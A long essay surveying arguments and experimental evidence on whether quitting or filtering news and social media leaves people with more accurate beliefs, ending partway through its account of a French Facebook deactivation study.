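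The argument applies to people who already know the truth about an issue. Someone who knows that vaccines do not cause autism but gives every contrary claim a fair hearing will spend hours on bad arguments and may end up doubting what they know. In later work on social media, Battaly adds that a respectful debate can harm bystanders by making a crank look like an expert. But she also thinks it is wrong to do nothing while falsehoods spread. She recommends dismissive engagement, such as posting a link that debunks a false story or reporting the story to the platform. A person who deletes the app cannot do either, so her argument supports ignoring the content of false claims more than it supports leaving social media.

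It is also unclear how many people live in such an environment. Battaly wrote that conditions were still very far from those in *1984*, and that some people could find fairly ordinary environments but that this was much harder for others.

People who are wrong often feel as certain as people who know. A man who has spent years in a forum that denies climate change may believe that he has the facts and that scientists are filling his feed with falsehoods. If he follows Battaly's advice, he will never correct his errors. She would answer that the advice is not meant for him, because he lacks the knowledge that makes closed-mindedness a virtue. C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher who studies echo chambers, recommends that people like him do nearly the opposite by temporarily suspending their beliefs about whom to trust and giving every source a fair hearing. Both recommendations may be right for the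 people they are meant for, but neither helps someone who doesn't know which group they are in.

### Arguments that a person cannot assess

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argues that people can have good reason not to listen to arguments even when they do not already know the truth. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), he recalls being convinced by Immanuel Velikovsky's radically different chronology of the ancient world, then by the rebuttals, and then by the replies to the rebuttals. Other cranks persuaded him too, although their theories contradicted one another. He concluded that in ancient history he could not judge whether an argument was true by how convincing he found it, and that he should stay with the mainstream view even when he could not answer an argument against it.

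Suppose a reader gives an unorthodox theory a 2 percent chance of being true, and would find its best advocate convincing 90 percent of the time if it were true and 80 percent of the time if it were false. Being convinced should then raise their estimate only to about 2.2 percent, because 0.02 × 0.9 ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.8) is about 0.022. An expert who starts at the same 2 percent, but would be convinced by a false theory only 10 percent of the time, should move to about 16 percent. This is consistent with Good's theorem, since a reader who cannot tell good arguments from bad ones gets almost no evidence from hearing them. A reader who knows they tend to be persuaded more than the evidence warrants has a reason not to listen.

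The policy preserves whatever beliefs a person started with, including mistakes. Somebody raised to believe that a rival religious group poisons wells could use it to dismiss every argument to the contrary. But Alexander applies it mostly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and he thinks that some people, such as specialists, need to take strange arguments seriously. Relying on expert opinion also corrects some of the errors that relying on upbringing would preserve. But the reader has to find out what the experts think and notice when they change their minds, and may well do this through the news.

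Alexander's point applies better to arguments than to ordinary reports. Deciding whether historians have misdated the Bronze Age takes expertise, but a reader can judge a report that a bridge has closed by whether the source is usually right about closures.

### Irrelevant news

Rolf Dobelli, a Swiss writer, makes a similar point to Bernecker's claim that some truths are trivial, but for a general audience. In his essay *Avoid News* (2010), he challenges readers to name one story, out of the roughly 10,000 they have read in the past year, that helped them make a better decision about something serious in their lives. He also complains that news focuses on the wrong part of a story. When a bridge collapses, reporters describe the driver whose car was on it, although the useful information is why the bridge failed and whether other bridges have the same weakness.

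Aaron Swartz, an American programmer and activist, had made a similar case in *I Hate the News* (2006). He thought a voter could learn more from a short guide to the candidates and issues just before an election than from months of daily reports. The guide would not give undue weight to the latest scandal, and its writers could wait until an investigation was over before covering it. The economist Bryan Caplan agrees that following daily news is mostly a waste of time and leaves people with a distorted picture of the world.

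If they are right, Ruth's score depends on how many of the false stories matter too. Suppose that only two of her 95 true stories matter to her, and the others are worth nothing. If every false story matters, she gains two points for the truths and loses 2.5 for the falsehoods, even with w at 1, and she would be better off not reading. But a false report about a film star's marriage is as trivial as a true one. If the same share of true and false stories matters, her average loss falls to about 0.05 points, and one falsehood must again outweigh 38 truths before she should stop. The argument from irrelevance shows that she is wasting her time, but not that she is becoming less accurate, unless the false stories are more consequential than the true ones.

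Dobelli's test also undervalues news that is useful mainly for rare warnings. A person may read thousands of useless stories before learning from one that a medicine they take is unsafe. People who have given up the news cannot count the warnings they missed, and people who followed it may forget the ones they used. Abstainers often reply that important news will reach them anyway, but then they are relying on their friends again. This objection is weaker against Swartz's suggestion to replace most daily news with slower, more thorough reading, though his suggestion works only for people who do that reading.

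### Repeated claims seem truer

People tend to judge a statement as truer if they have encountered it before. This illusory truth effect is one reason to doubt that readers can protect themselves from false claims. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino published the first demonstration of it in 1977. They gave students 60 plausible statements, some true and some false, in each of three sessions two weeks apart. Twenty of the statements appeared every time. The average truth rating of those twenty rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of the other statements hardly changed.

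Henderson, Simons and Barr, in *The Trajectory of Truth* (2021), tested how long the effect lasts, using data from 567 people. Participants saw some statements once, then rated the truth of those statements and new ones immediately, a day, a week or a month later. Across all four delays, repeated statements averaged 4.52 out of 7 and new ones 4.14. The gap shrank over time but was still there after a month. The repeated statements came from the same researchers both times, so the repetition was no extra evidence that they were true.

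Pennycook, Cannon and Rand found a similar effect with fake news headlines that had actually circulated, in *Prior exposure increases perceived accuracy of fake news* (2018). Seeing a headline once made people rate it as somewhat more accurate later, even when it was labelled as disputed by fact-checkers. Repetition did not make absurd claims, such as that the earth is a perfect square, more believable. Social media shows people many headlines that they never click on, so this is some reason to think that scrolling past a rumour can do harm.

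However, the illusory truth effect also makes true statements seem truer. If someone's feed contains far more truth than falsehood, repetition mostly strengthens correct beliefs, and cutting back weakens those beliefs too. The effect is also modest. An increase of about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale may sway someone who is undecided, but it will seldom persuade someone who firmly disbelieves a claim. The effect therefore counts most strongly against sources that often repeat the same falsehoods, and only weakly against a newspaper that makes an occasional error.

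### A distorted sense of risk

News can also give people false beliefs even when every story is accurate. People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the availability heuristic. Reporters choose to cover deaths that are unusual and violent, so readers can recall many murders and few strokes.

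Combs and Slovic (1979) measured this imbalance in two American newspapers. Disease killed almost a hundred times as many people as homicide, but the newspapers ran about three times as many articles on homicide. People tended to overestimate deaths from causes that the newspapers covered heavily. A news quiz would not detect this kind of error, because a reader could correctly identify every murder reported that month and still be badly wrong about the murder rate.

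The correlation does not prove that newspapers caused the mistakes, since editors and readers may find the same deaths memorable. *News Media and Crime Perceptions* (Mastrorocco and Minale, 2018) provides better evidence of cause. Italy switched to digital television region by region between 2008 and 2012, which gave viewers more channels and drew them away from several that reported a lot of crime. As each region switched, its residents became less concerned about crime. The change was mostly among people aged 65 and over, who watched the most television.

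People who become less worried do not necessarily estimate the risk more accurately, since they can also worry too little. Someone who stops watching crime reports does not learn the crime rate by doing so, and may keep the impression they already had. An American who gave up the news in 1995, convinced that violent crime was rising, could have kept believing that while it fell by nearly half over the next two decades. A few minutes with the official statistics would correct that impression, but the person would have to think of looking.

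## The case for staying informed, and two positions in between

Critics of cutting back argue first that most of what people read is true, so someone who reads less will miss more truths than falsehoods. Other writers take one of two positions in between. Some advise people to keep reading but choose what to ignore. Others think one person's reading habits hardly matter, because people get most of their political beliefs from parties and those around them.

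### Losing more truths than falsehoods

Alberto Acerbi, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made this argument with a computer simulation in 2022. They scored a simulated public on how much reliable information and how much misinformation it accepted. According to Nieman Lab (2022), a site about the future of journalism, raising acceptance of reliable news slightly, for example by 1 percent, improved the score more than ending all belief in misinformation. The result held for a wide range of assumptions, even when believing misinformation reduced trust in reliable sources, within plausible limits.

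Acerbi and colleagues were advising people who fight misinformation, not readers thinking of quitting Facebook, but a simple version of their reasoning applies to both. Let m be the share of the claims a person sees that are false, t the rate at which they accept true claims, and f the rate at which they accept false ones. If each true belief earns a point and each false belief loses one, the average score per claim is:

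score = (1 − m)t − mf

Suppose m is 0.05, t is 0.6 and f is 0.3. Out of 1,000 claims, this person sees 950 true ones and accepts 570, and sees 50 false ones and accepts 15. Their score is 0.570 − 0.015, or 0.555. Accepting no false claims would raise it by 0.015, and so would accepting just under 62 percent of true claims instead of 60. (A rise of one percentage point would be enough if m were below about 3.2 percent.) If they halved their reading instead, they would hold seven or eight fewer false beliefs and 285 fewer true ones.

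Reading lowers this person's score only if mf is greater than (1 − m)t, that is, if m is greater than t/(t + f). Here t/(t + f) is 67 percent, so more than two thirds of what they see would have to be false. If a false belief counts w times as much as a true one, the threshold falls to t/(t + wf).

| Weight of a false belief (w) | Break-even share if the reader accepts 60% of truths and 30% of falsehoods | Break-even share if the reader accepts 60% of both |
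|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 5 | 29% | 17% |
| 10 | 17% | 9% |
| 38 | 5% | 3% |

Only the ratio of t to f matters, so Ruth, who is also twice as likely to accept a truth as a falsehood, had the same threshold of 38. The reader in the last column cannot tell true from false, but with equal weights, even this reader gains from any source that is more than half true.

Most people can tell true news from false news to some degree. Pfänder and Altay combined data from 194,438 participants in 40 countries and found that people rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 SD, a large difference. In the studies with data on individuals, about 80 percent of participants could tell the two apart at least somewhat. People also erred slightly towards doubt, as their errors were 0.32 SD larger for true news than for false news. This fits Acerbi and colleagues' view that people have more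 to gain from believing reliable news than from doubting unreliable news.

The researchers in these experiments asked people to judge accuracy, which may have made them more careful than someone scrolling through a feed. The false headlines were also mostly ones that fact-checkers had already rated false. Three papers in the meta-analysis instead used headlines collected automatically as news outlets published them. Their participants were worse at telling true from false and erred towards believing too much. So f may be higher in an ordinary feed than the experiments suggest. But with m at 5 percent, reading would still help even if f equaled t, unless a false belief counted at least 19 times as much as a true one.

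Under the same formula, becoming warier of everything can do more harm than good. If someone stops believing any falsehoods but their acceptance of truths falls from 60 to 58 percent, they lose 0.019 and gain only 0.015. Pfänder and Altay cite evidence that media literacy tips, fact-checks and educational games can reduce belief in false news but also make people doubt true news.

Raising t may not be easy either. Acerbi and colleagues suggest methods such as adding boxes that explain who reported a story and how. Several studies found that these boxes made stories more credible to readers. Labels that rate the reliability of news sources have a weaker record. They led the 10% of people with the lowest-quality news diets to read better news, but often had no effect overall.

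### What the formula leaves out

A score that weights all falsehoods equally doesn't reflect how much harm some of them do. Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2023), in *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions*, imagine a source that is 90 percent true but spreads falsehoods about a minority group in the other 10 percent. At the acceptance rates above, reading it scores 0.51 points per claim. If people trusted it more and accepted 80 percent of everything it published, the score would rise to 0.64, even though this might lead to discrimination and violence against the group.

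m is also hard to estimate. A count of fabricated stories will miss what Tay and colleagues call paltering, which misleads without being literally false. It may also miss the errors of respected sources, and they give the example of mainstream coverage of Iraq's alleged weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Bernecker's definition of fake news includes misleading true reports, which would make m higher still. This is probably the best reply to the argument from arithmetic, but with equal weights it would require m to rise from 5 percent to 67 percent.

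The formula treats t and f as fixed, but both seem to depend on what else people are reading. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* describes an experiment by Orchinik and colleagues in which some participants saw mostly true claims and others saw mostly false ones. The first group was more likely to accept false claims, and the second was more likely to reject true ones. People who see mostly true claims may therefore be easier to fool, but they rarely encounter false ones. When most claims are false, wariness protects people from believing them but also leads people to reject some of the few true claims they see.

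More seriously, the formula leaves out repetition. It counts every claim as a possible new belief, but a reader who sees ten reports of the same election result learns the result once. Someone who halves their reading may still see five of those reports and learn the same result. The loss of 285 true beliefs is therefore an upper estimate for a heavy reader, and the first half hour of news each day is probably worth much more than the third. Repeated rumours, however, may do additional harm through the illusory truth effect.

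Finally, 5 percent is an average. If a few people see most of the false content, as studies of measured exposure suggest, staying can be the better choice under the formula for most readers, and quitting for those few.

### "I would have heard about it by now"

People also learn from what the news does not report. Someone who hears a rumour that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed can reject it because they would have heard. Sanford Goldberg, the philosopher who wrote about coverage reliability, has studied when this inference is sound. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* lists the five conditions that he thinks it must meet to give knowledge:

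1. Some source is inclined to report on matters of this kind.
2. The source reliably finds out about them and publishes what it finds.
3. Enough time has passed for it to do so.
4. The person has not come across a report.
5. The person would have come across one if it existed.

Someone who has given up the news will nearly always meet condition 4, but only because they fail condition 5. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a manufacturer will recall her blood pressure medicine this year. While she follows the news, she has a 95 percent chance of hearing about a recall. If the year passes without a report, the chance that a recall took place falls to 0.1 × 0.05 ÷ (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9), or about 0.6 percent. If she stops following the news and has only a 30 percent chance of hearing from somebody else, it falls only to 0.1 × 0.7 ÷ (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9), or about 7 percent. (Both sums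 assume that nobody falsely reports a recall.)

Hearing nothing about her medicine used to be good evidence that it was safe, but is now weak evidence. If she still reasons as she did before, she will be more than ten times too confident that it is safe. A quiz on recent headlines would not reveal this error, because it concerns something she has heard nothing about.

Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, generalize Goldberg's account. If a source reliably supplies evidence for a claim whenever the claim is true, the absence of that evidence is good reason to believe the claim is false. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is right only when nobody reliable has been looking, or when the person drawing the inference has not been following the source.

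People who follow the news closely, like those who ignore it, can wrongly assume that they would have heard about something if it were true. In the Illinois Times, Goldberg recalls a friend who denied that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply over two decades. The friend was sure he would have heard, but the fall had received little coverage. Goldberg thinks the assumption is also risky for subjects such as conditions in a local prison, and for local news in general, because many people have not noticed how many local outlets have closed.

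*How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* gives a harsher example. Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the 1980s, hears a colleague say that the police keep stopping black drivers for no good reason. Jim dismisses the claim because he has seen nothing about it in the *Detroit Free Press*. In the example, the colleague is right and the paper has not covered the story. Jim would have had more reason to believe his colleague if he had known how little the paper reported on the subject.

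This kind of inference therefore requires listening, but listening is not enough. News of the Eiffel Tower's collapse would reach almost anybody, so someone who has cut back loses nothing there. They lose most on subjects that journalists cover well but friends seldom mention, such as drug recalls, changes in tax rules and council decisions. They can limit the damage by looking up whatever matters to them and otherwise admitting that they do not know. Someone who abstains and does this may be less misled than a heavy social media user who wrongly thinks all important news shows up in their feed.

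### Critical ignoring

Critical ignoring aims to filter out mainly falsehoods. In *Critical Ignoring as a Core Competence for Digital Citizens*, Kozyreva, Wineburg and colleagues (2022) argue that schools should teach people what to ignore as well as how to read closely. They reason that nobody has time to think critically about everything online, and that a person who carefully examines a worthless page has already given its owner the attention they wanted.

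Kozyreva and colleagues recommend three strategies. One is self-nudging, which means arranging one's own devices so that distractions are harder to reach. A person first identifies what keeps drawing them in, then changes the settings, for example by switching off notifications, choosing fixed times for messages to arrive, setting a time limit or turning the screen grey. A more radical step is to deactivate the most distracting apps for a while. In Nieman Lab's *What's the best way to deal with a flood of misinformation?* (2022), they concede that people who do this may become less informed, but say the aim is to give people control over their time and attention, not to optimise the information they take in. Self-nudging is therefore a filter only in a loose sense, because a time limit cuts off good and bad articles alike.

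Lateral reading does sort sources by quality. Hertwig, Kozyreva and colleagues (2023), in *‘Critical Ignoring’ May Be Just as Vital as Critical Thinking*, describe roughly these steps:

1. On reaching an unfamiliar site, put off reading it, however professional it looks.
2. Open new browser tabs and search for the organisation or person behind it.
3. See what other sources say about them and about the site's claims.
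4. Return and read the site only if it seems worth the time.

The method comes from a study that compared professional fact-checkers with undergraduates at an elite university and historians with doctorates. The fact-checkers left an unfamiliar site almost at once and needed only seconds to judge whether to trust it. Many students and academics read the page closely, as school taught them to, which works badly when its owner has designed it to look like serious research.

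The remaining strategy is not to feed the trolls. When someone online is harassing people or staging a debate about settled science, the reader blocks the person and reports them to the platform instead of arguing or retaliating. Kozyreva and colleagues cite a count in which 12 people were behind close to 65 percent of the anti-vaccine content posted to Facebook and Twitter in February and March 2021. Battaly's dismissive engagement is similar but allows a brief public reply. Her approach does more for bystanders but gives the troll more attention than silence does.

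### How good a filter has to be

Filtering looks most attractive when a few sources supply most of the falsehoods. Suppose the reader in the earlier example, who sees 950 true claims and 50 false ones, gets 40 of the false claims and ten of the true ones from a single forum. By dropping the forum, the reader would avoid 12 of their 15 false beliefs and lose only six of their 570 true ones. If they dropped every source, they would avoid the other three false beliefs but lose the remaining 564 true ones.

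If falsehoods are scattered across many sources, the filter has to be very precise. At the rates above, a reader who gives true and false beliefs equal weight gains from a filter only if it is more than 38 times as likely to remove a false claim as a true one. A filter that catches 76 percent of false claims must therefore remove less than 2 percent of true ones. If the reader gives a false belief five times the weight of a true one, the same filter can remove up to 10 percent of true claims.

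This calculation assumes that the reader does not replace what they have dropped. Kozyreva and colleagues have in mind someone with more to read than they have time for. If that person replaces the dropped claims with others that have passed the same filter, any filter that removes a larger share of the false claims than of the true ones will help. For example, if it removes half of the false claims and a tenth of the true ones, the false share of what they read falls from 5 percent to about 2.8 percent, and their score rises from 0.555 to 0.574. The same filter would lower the score of someone who spent the freed time on something other than reading.

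People also have to choose the right sources to drop. Kozyreva and colleagues acknowledge the irony that ignoring information well takes knowledge, because a person has to recognise the signs of an untrustworthy source. The man in the climate denial forum may decide to filter out the scientists. Lateral reading would have him rely on several outside sources instead of his own judgement, but it helps only if he accepts those sources. People who use it also judge a whole site or author at once, and Tay and colleagues point out that trustworthiness can vary by topic. For example, a news organisation may be fair about politics at home but biased about other countries.

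Some evidence suggests that people can learn the skill. *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* cites several classroom studies in which teaching students to work like fact-checkers improved their ability to evaluate digital information. It adds that Swedish students may find this hard, especially those who already think they are good at it. Students who can check a site during a lesson also may not bother when a friend sends them a link.

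### Keeping watch instead of keeping up

Critical ignoring concerns which sources to read. The American sociologist Michael Schudson asked how closely citizens need to follow public affairs. In *The Good Citizen* (1998), he compared them to parents watching small children at a swimming pool, who are ready to act if a child gets into trouble but are not studying the scene. Schudson's "monitorial citizen" similarly scans the headlines, which is often sufficient, and reads further when something has gone wrong.

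The American political scientist John Zaller turned this into advice for journalists in *A New Standard of News Quality* (2003). He rejected what he called the Full News standard, which expects the news to give citizens enough information to form opinions on all the major issues. He thought that few people would ever read that much, and that mass news should instead work like a burglar alarm, leaving people alone most of the time but covering urgent problems so prominently that hardly anyone can miss them.

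Zaller's case depends on other people doing the detailed work. Party activists and interest groups study an official's record and raise the alarm if they find a problem, and voters can use the groups' positions as a guide. He cites Arthur Lupia's research on five complicated California ballot measures, in which voters who knew only the rival groups' positions chose nearly as well as voters who knew the details. Those voters had few accurate beliefs about the measures. Zaller's standard therefore supports the idea that people can know less and still vote sensibly, but it doesn't show that knowing less makes their beliefs more accurate.

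The standard also depends on the alarm ringing when it should. Zaller drew on a study of local newspapers' coverage of 25 members of the US House of Representatives, 22 of whom were seeking re-election. Newspapers ran an average of 81 articles on each of the five races that turned out to be close, and about 18 on each of the others. But the *Chicago Sun-Times* ran only 16 on a close race. Its readers could easily have inferred from the sparse coverage that the race was not competitive, which is the mistake Goldberg warns about.

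In *The Burglar Alarm That Just Keeps Ringing*, Bennett replied to Zaller that an alarm is no use if it rings too often. Loud, dramatic coverage could also worsen readers' distorted sense of risk. Zaller's example of a good alarm was the uproar in 1992 after Vice President Dan Quayle criticised a television character, Murphy Brown, for having a child outside marriage. He thought it drew ordinary people into a serious debate about families, but he acknowledged that much of the coverage presented opposing views without trying to establish which was right.

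Unlike someone who gives up the news, Schudson's citizen scans the headlines and would come across reports of a war or a drug recall. If they haven't seen any, they can infer that no such event has probably occurred, but a lack of headlines about less dramatic matters, such as prison conditions, is very weak evidence. For someone who wants to spend less time on the news without losing track of major events, reading headlines for ten minutes a day is probably better than giving up the news entirely, though how accurate their beliefs are will depend on whose headlines they read.

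### When parties and peers matter more

Zaller's work also gives reasons to doubt an assumption shared by the positions so far, that changing what a person sees will change what they believe. In a 1992 book on public opinion, he argued that people take many of their political views from the leaders of their own side, and that they resist an opposing message only if they have picked up a cue that it conflicts with their side's position. He admitted that he had no direct evidence that cues explain the resistance. On this view, someone who quits Facebook is still a Democrat or a Republican and will soon hear their party's positions from somebody else.

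Zaller compared Americans' opinions on pardoning President Nixon in 1974 with their opinions on impeaching President Clinton in 1998. Supporters of each party were more forgiving of their own president, and this gap was wider among the better informed. If information made people even-handed, the gap should have been narrower among them. But these were opinions about punishment, not beliefs about what the presidents had done. People may also follow politics more closely because they are committed partisans, in which case the information did not cause the gap.

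Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis provides evidence closer to factual belief. People were about as good at telling true headlines from false ones whether or not the headlines suited their politics, but they were much more likely to doubt those that did not. In the formula, partisanship lowers both t and f for news that favours the other side. Reading more or less of that news does not change either rate.

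The wider information environment may also matter more than any one person's habits because changes to it reach more people. If a dozen people write most of the anti-vaccine posts, a platform can protect everybody by removing them, while a reader who blocks them protects only one person. Tay and colleagues say such measures, which target the sources of misinformation, rest on the idea that only structural change brings lasting improvement, and they warn of censorship and misuse. Kozyreva and colleagues agree that critical ignoring is no substitute for action by platforms and regulators.

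Individual choices may still have an effect. Parties have no position on whether a bridge has closed or a medicine is unsafe, and people mostly learn such things from the news or from each other. Even on crime, where parties take sides, the change in Italian television made people less worried. The argument from partisanship is strongest for a narrow set of disputed political claims, such as whether an election was fair, and many people hope to escape those same claims when they leave social media.

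### What divides the four positions

People who want to cut back, stay exposed, filter or change the wider environment disagree partly about values. No experiment can establish how much worse it is to believe a falsehood than to miss a truth. But they also rely on different answers to several factual questions:

- How much of what people see is false, and does most of it reach only a few of them? The case for staying exposed depends on m being low, and the case for filtering is strongest if a few sources supply most of the falsehoods.
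- How well do people tell true from false when nobody has asked them to? If they accept most of what they scroll past, false content does more harm than experiments on headlines suggest.
- What do people read, watch and hear after they leave? Abstainers who get the main events from friends or other media lose few truths, though the rumours may reach them the same way.
- Can people pick the right sources to drop, and will they keep doing so outside a classroom?
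- Do beliefs about disputed political facts change at all when a person's media use changes?

Deactivation experiments can test some of these answers. If the defenders of cutting back are right, people who quit a platform should hold fewer misperceptions without losing much news knowledge. If people mostly see truths, as Acerbi and colleagues think, quitting should reduce news knowledge and hardly affect misperceptions. But the view that parties and peers shape beliefs also predicts little change in misperceptions, so finding little change would not show which explanation is right. Trials that pay people to follow more news can help separate the two, because defenders of staying informed expect extra reporting to correct beliefs even on subjects where the parties disagree.

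## What people knew and believed after quitting Facebook or Instagram

In three large experiments, two in the United States and one in France, researchers paid people to leave Facebook and then tested what they knew. In all three, the people who left knew less about recent news than those who stayed. Only one experiment found any sign that the people who left also believed fewer false claims, and that result fell short of the standard the researchers had set in advance.

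### The 2018 midterm study

The earliest of the three studies took place in the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections, with 2,743 Facebook users. Allcott and colleagues found that deactivating Facebook lowered their index of news knowledge by 0.19 standard deviations. The index combines quiz scores with participants' own reports of how closely they followed the news. On the quiz alone, the drop was smaller and similar to the one the 2020 study later found.

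Scores on the fake news stories did not change detectably. This is only weak evidence that quitting has no effect on false beliefs, because the quiz had just five such stories and many participants might not have seen them on Facebook even if they had stayed.

### The 2020 election study

The 2020 study was much larger, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. On each platform, one group stayed off for six weeks and the other for one week. Meta switched the accounts off in late September and restored the last of them on 4 November, the day after the presidential election. Participants answered the final survey over the next two weeks. Its questions about news and facts came from true and false stories that had circulated widely during the break. Meta's outside fact-checkers had decided which stories were false.

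Allcott and colleagues found that quitting Facebook moved the two main tests in opposite directions:

| Test | Effect of quitting Facebook | Gap between graduates and non-graduates | Significant by the study's standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| News knowledge (real events or plausible inventions) | −0.098 SD | 0.54 SD | Yes |
| Fact knowledge (true statements or circulating misinformation) | +0.042 SD | 0.57 SD | No |
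| Combined index, including knowledge of candidates' policies | −0.033 SD | not given | No |

People who quit had a clear but modest loss of news knowledge, equal to 18 percent of the gap between graduates and non-graduates. Their fact knowledge increased by about 7 percent of the corresponding gap, but this gain may be due to chance.

The study's stricter standard required a q-value below 0.05. A q-value adjusts for the number of outcomes tested. The gain in fact knowledge had an ordinary p-value of 0.012, which would pass in a study with a single outcome, but its q-value was 0.132. This means that if researchers accepted every result at least as strong as this one, they should expect roughly 13 percent of them to be false alarms. The unadjusted 95 percent interval, calculated from the p-value, runs from about 0.01 to 0.075 SD, so the gain is probably small even if it is real.

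The combined index hardly moved, with an interval from −0.069 to 0.003, because the loss and the possible gain partly offset each other.

If a standard deviation counts equally on both tests, quitting did more harm than good. The two effects would cancel out if a gain in fact knowledge were worth about 2.3 times as much as an equal gain in news knowledge (0.098 ÷ 0.042). This is far below the factor of 38 in the earlier example because the researchers built the fact-knowledge test around rumours that were already spreading widely, whereas most claims in an ordinary feed are true. Many people would accept a factor of 2.3 for claims about election fraud, but the gain in fact knowledge may not exist.

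Quitting Instagram had no detectable effect on the combined index. The interval ran from −0.028 to 0.050, so the data are hard to reconcile with a loss even as large as the one estimated for Facebook. Participants had spent less time on Instagram than on Facebook before quitting. In the control groups, people whose phones the researchers tracked used the Facebook app for about 43 minutes a day and Instagram's for about 16.

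### The stories people missed and the rumours they doubted

On individual questions, Allcott and colleagues also found that people who had quit Facebook were less likely to know that undercover agents had foiled a militia's plot to kidnap Michigan governor Gretchen Whitmer, that Pope Francis had spoken in favour of same-sex civil unions, or that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court. They were more likely to believe, falsely, that Donald Trump had announced an end to his public rallies because of the risk from COVID-19.

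These were major stories, so the result counts somewhat against abstainers' expectation that important news will reach them anyway. The average effect was small, so most quitters who would otherwise have known about Barrett presumably still did, but some evidently did not.

The question about the rallies shows how missing the news can lead to a false belief. Trump was still holding rallies the day before the election, so anyone who had seen reports of them had good reason to reject the claim. Someone who had seen fewer reports had to judge the claim by how it sounded, and it sounded quite plausible during a pandemic.

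On the fact test, quitters were less likely than the control group to believe three false statements: that Hunter Biden's laptop contained proof that his father, Joe Biden, had taken bribes from foreign powers, that people had cast millions of fraudulent ballots in the election, and that Joe Biden was a paedophile. Quitters accepted the true statements as often as the control group did, so time away doesn't seem to have simply made them warier of everything. This pattern would be expected if Facebook had been spreading these rumours.

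This is the most direct evidence from these experiments that leaving Facebook reduces false beliefs, but it has several weaknesses. People who had quit tended to answer the final survey earlier than the control group, while opinions were changing quickly. Between 4 and 16 November, Republicans' faith in the election fell substantially and Democrats' faith rose. A Republican who answered on 5 November had heard fewer claims of fraud than one who answered on the 15th, regardless of Facebook use. Republicans who had quit at first seemed to have more faith in the election than those in the control group, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for response date. The same problem could explain part of the difference in beliefs about fraudulent ballots.

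It is also odd that quitting did not change how much people agreed that elections are conducted without fraud. A real drop in the belief that people had cast millions of fraudulent ballots should have affected that answer.

All three false statements also hurt Biden. Some people may agree with a damaging claim about an opponent to show which side they are on, not because they believe it. Those who had quit Facebook reported slightly fewer votes for Trump relative to Biden, although this result also missed the study's threshold. A small shift in loyalty could therefore have lowered agreement with all three statements. But a lasting change in belief could also have reduced votes for Trump, and the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

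Among Democrats, quitting Facebook significantly lowered the combined knowledge index. This may be because few Democrats had believed these claims about Biden, so they lost a source of news but had few false beliefs to correct. If so, whether quitting makes people more accurate depends partly on whether the circulating rumours suit their politics.

People who left Facebook also came to trust political information from Facebook less, by 0.040 SD, while their trust in other sources stayed the same. People who left Instagram also trusted Instagram less. Allcott and colleagues suggest that time away may have made people more aware of how much poor information they had been seeing. That would help someone who trusts a feed more than its accuracy warrants, even after they return, but a change this small would make very little difference.

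### Where the time went

What people learn after quitting depends on what they do instead. In the 2018 study, Allcott and colleagues found that people who quit Facebook spent less time online overall and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They did not generally replace Facebook with a newspaper.

The 2020 study measured this more precisely, because 5,691 of the Facebook participants let the researchers track the apps and websites they used. Compared with the control group, those who had quit Facebook spent about two more minutes a day on Instagram, eight more on other social apps such as YouTube, Twitter and Snapchat, and one more on news apps. These 11 minutes are about 26 percent of the 43 that the control group spent on the Facebook app. The other 32 minutes went to other kinds of apps or to activities the researchers could not see.

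Participants also reported how often they had got political information from each of eight kinds of source. The control group reported an average of 26 times a week, and people who had quit reported about one fewer, a difference of 4 percent. Those who quit got less from online news outlets and from national, cable and local television, and those who quit Facebook also got less from the radio.

People who left Facebook also reported getting less news from television channels. Allcott and colleagues think one explanation is that these channels post on Facebook, so someone who watches a CNN clip there may count it as news from CNN. They add that people away from Facebook may also have paid less attention to politics elsewhere, or may have misremembered their habits. Whichever explanation is right, the extra minute a day they spent on news apps did not make up for the lost news.

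People who quit Instagram spent about eight more minutes a day on other social apps, which is half the time the control group spent on Instagram. They spent hardly any more time on news apps. They had partly replaced one feed with another, which may be another reason their knowledge did not change.

Participants in these studies could spend the freed time however they liked. Someone who deletes Facebook and spends even ten of the 43 minutes reading a good newspaper may well end up better informed than before, but neither American study tested this replacement.

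### Quitting with advice in France

In *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment during the 2022 French presidential election. Participants in earlier trials had stopped using Facebook but kept their other habits, so the French team also sent some of its participants advice on what to do instead.

The polling firm Ipsos recruited 2,246 regular Facebook users who said they would leave for several weeks in return for €80. The researchers randomly chose 547 to deactivate their accounts and another 570 to deactivate and receive advice. The rest kept using Facebook. The experiment began on 1 April, and participants could return on 25 April, the day after the final round of voting.

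Participants judged 12 headlines in each of two later surveys. Six reported real events from the past week, and the other six were plausible but made up. Half of each set was about politics, and the rest was about subjects such as sport and entertainment.

In the final survey, people who had deactivated without advice scored 0.07 SD lower on political news than the control group. They recognised fewer of the true political headlines, but their belief in the false ones did not change. They knew as much about sport and entertainment as everyone else. They reported spending less time on political news, which is consistent with the results in the United States.

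Arceneaux and colleagues found evidence that deactivation had no effect on belief in false headlines. Their Bayes factor of 0.06 means that the data were about 17 times more likely if deactivation had no effect than if it had the kind of effect they tested for. This does not contradict the American finding, which was about rumours that had actually circulated. The French researchers used headlines that imitated fake news, and leaving Facebook could hardly reduce belief in headlines that nobody had seen there.

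The advice came in four messages between the two rounds of voting. One warned that social media can be addictive and suggested removing apps, seeing friends and looking for news offline. Another explained that misinformation is common online and recommended steps such as checking a claim against other sources. The other two covered privacy and staying civil in arguments. Similar short messages had worked in earlier survey experiments, though researchers had usually measured the results immediately.

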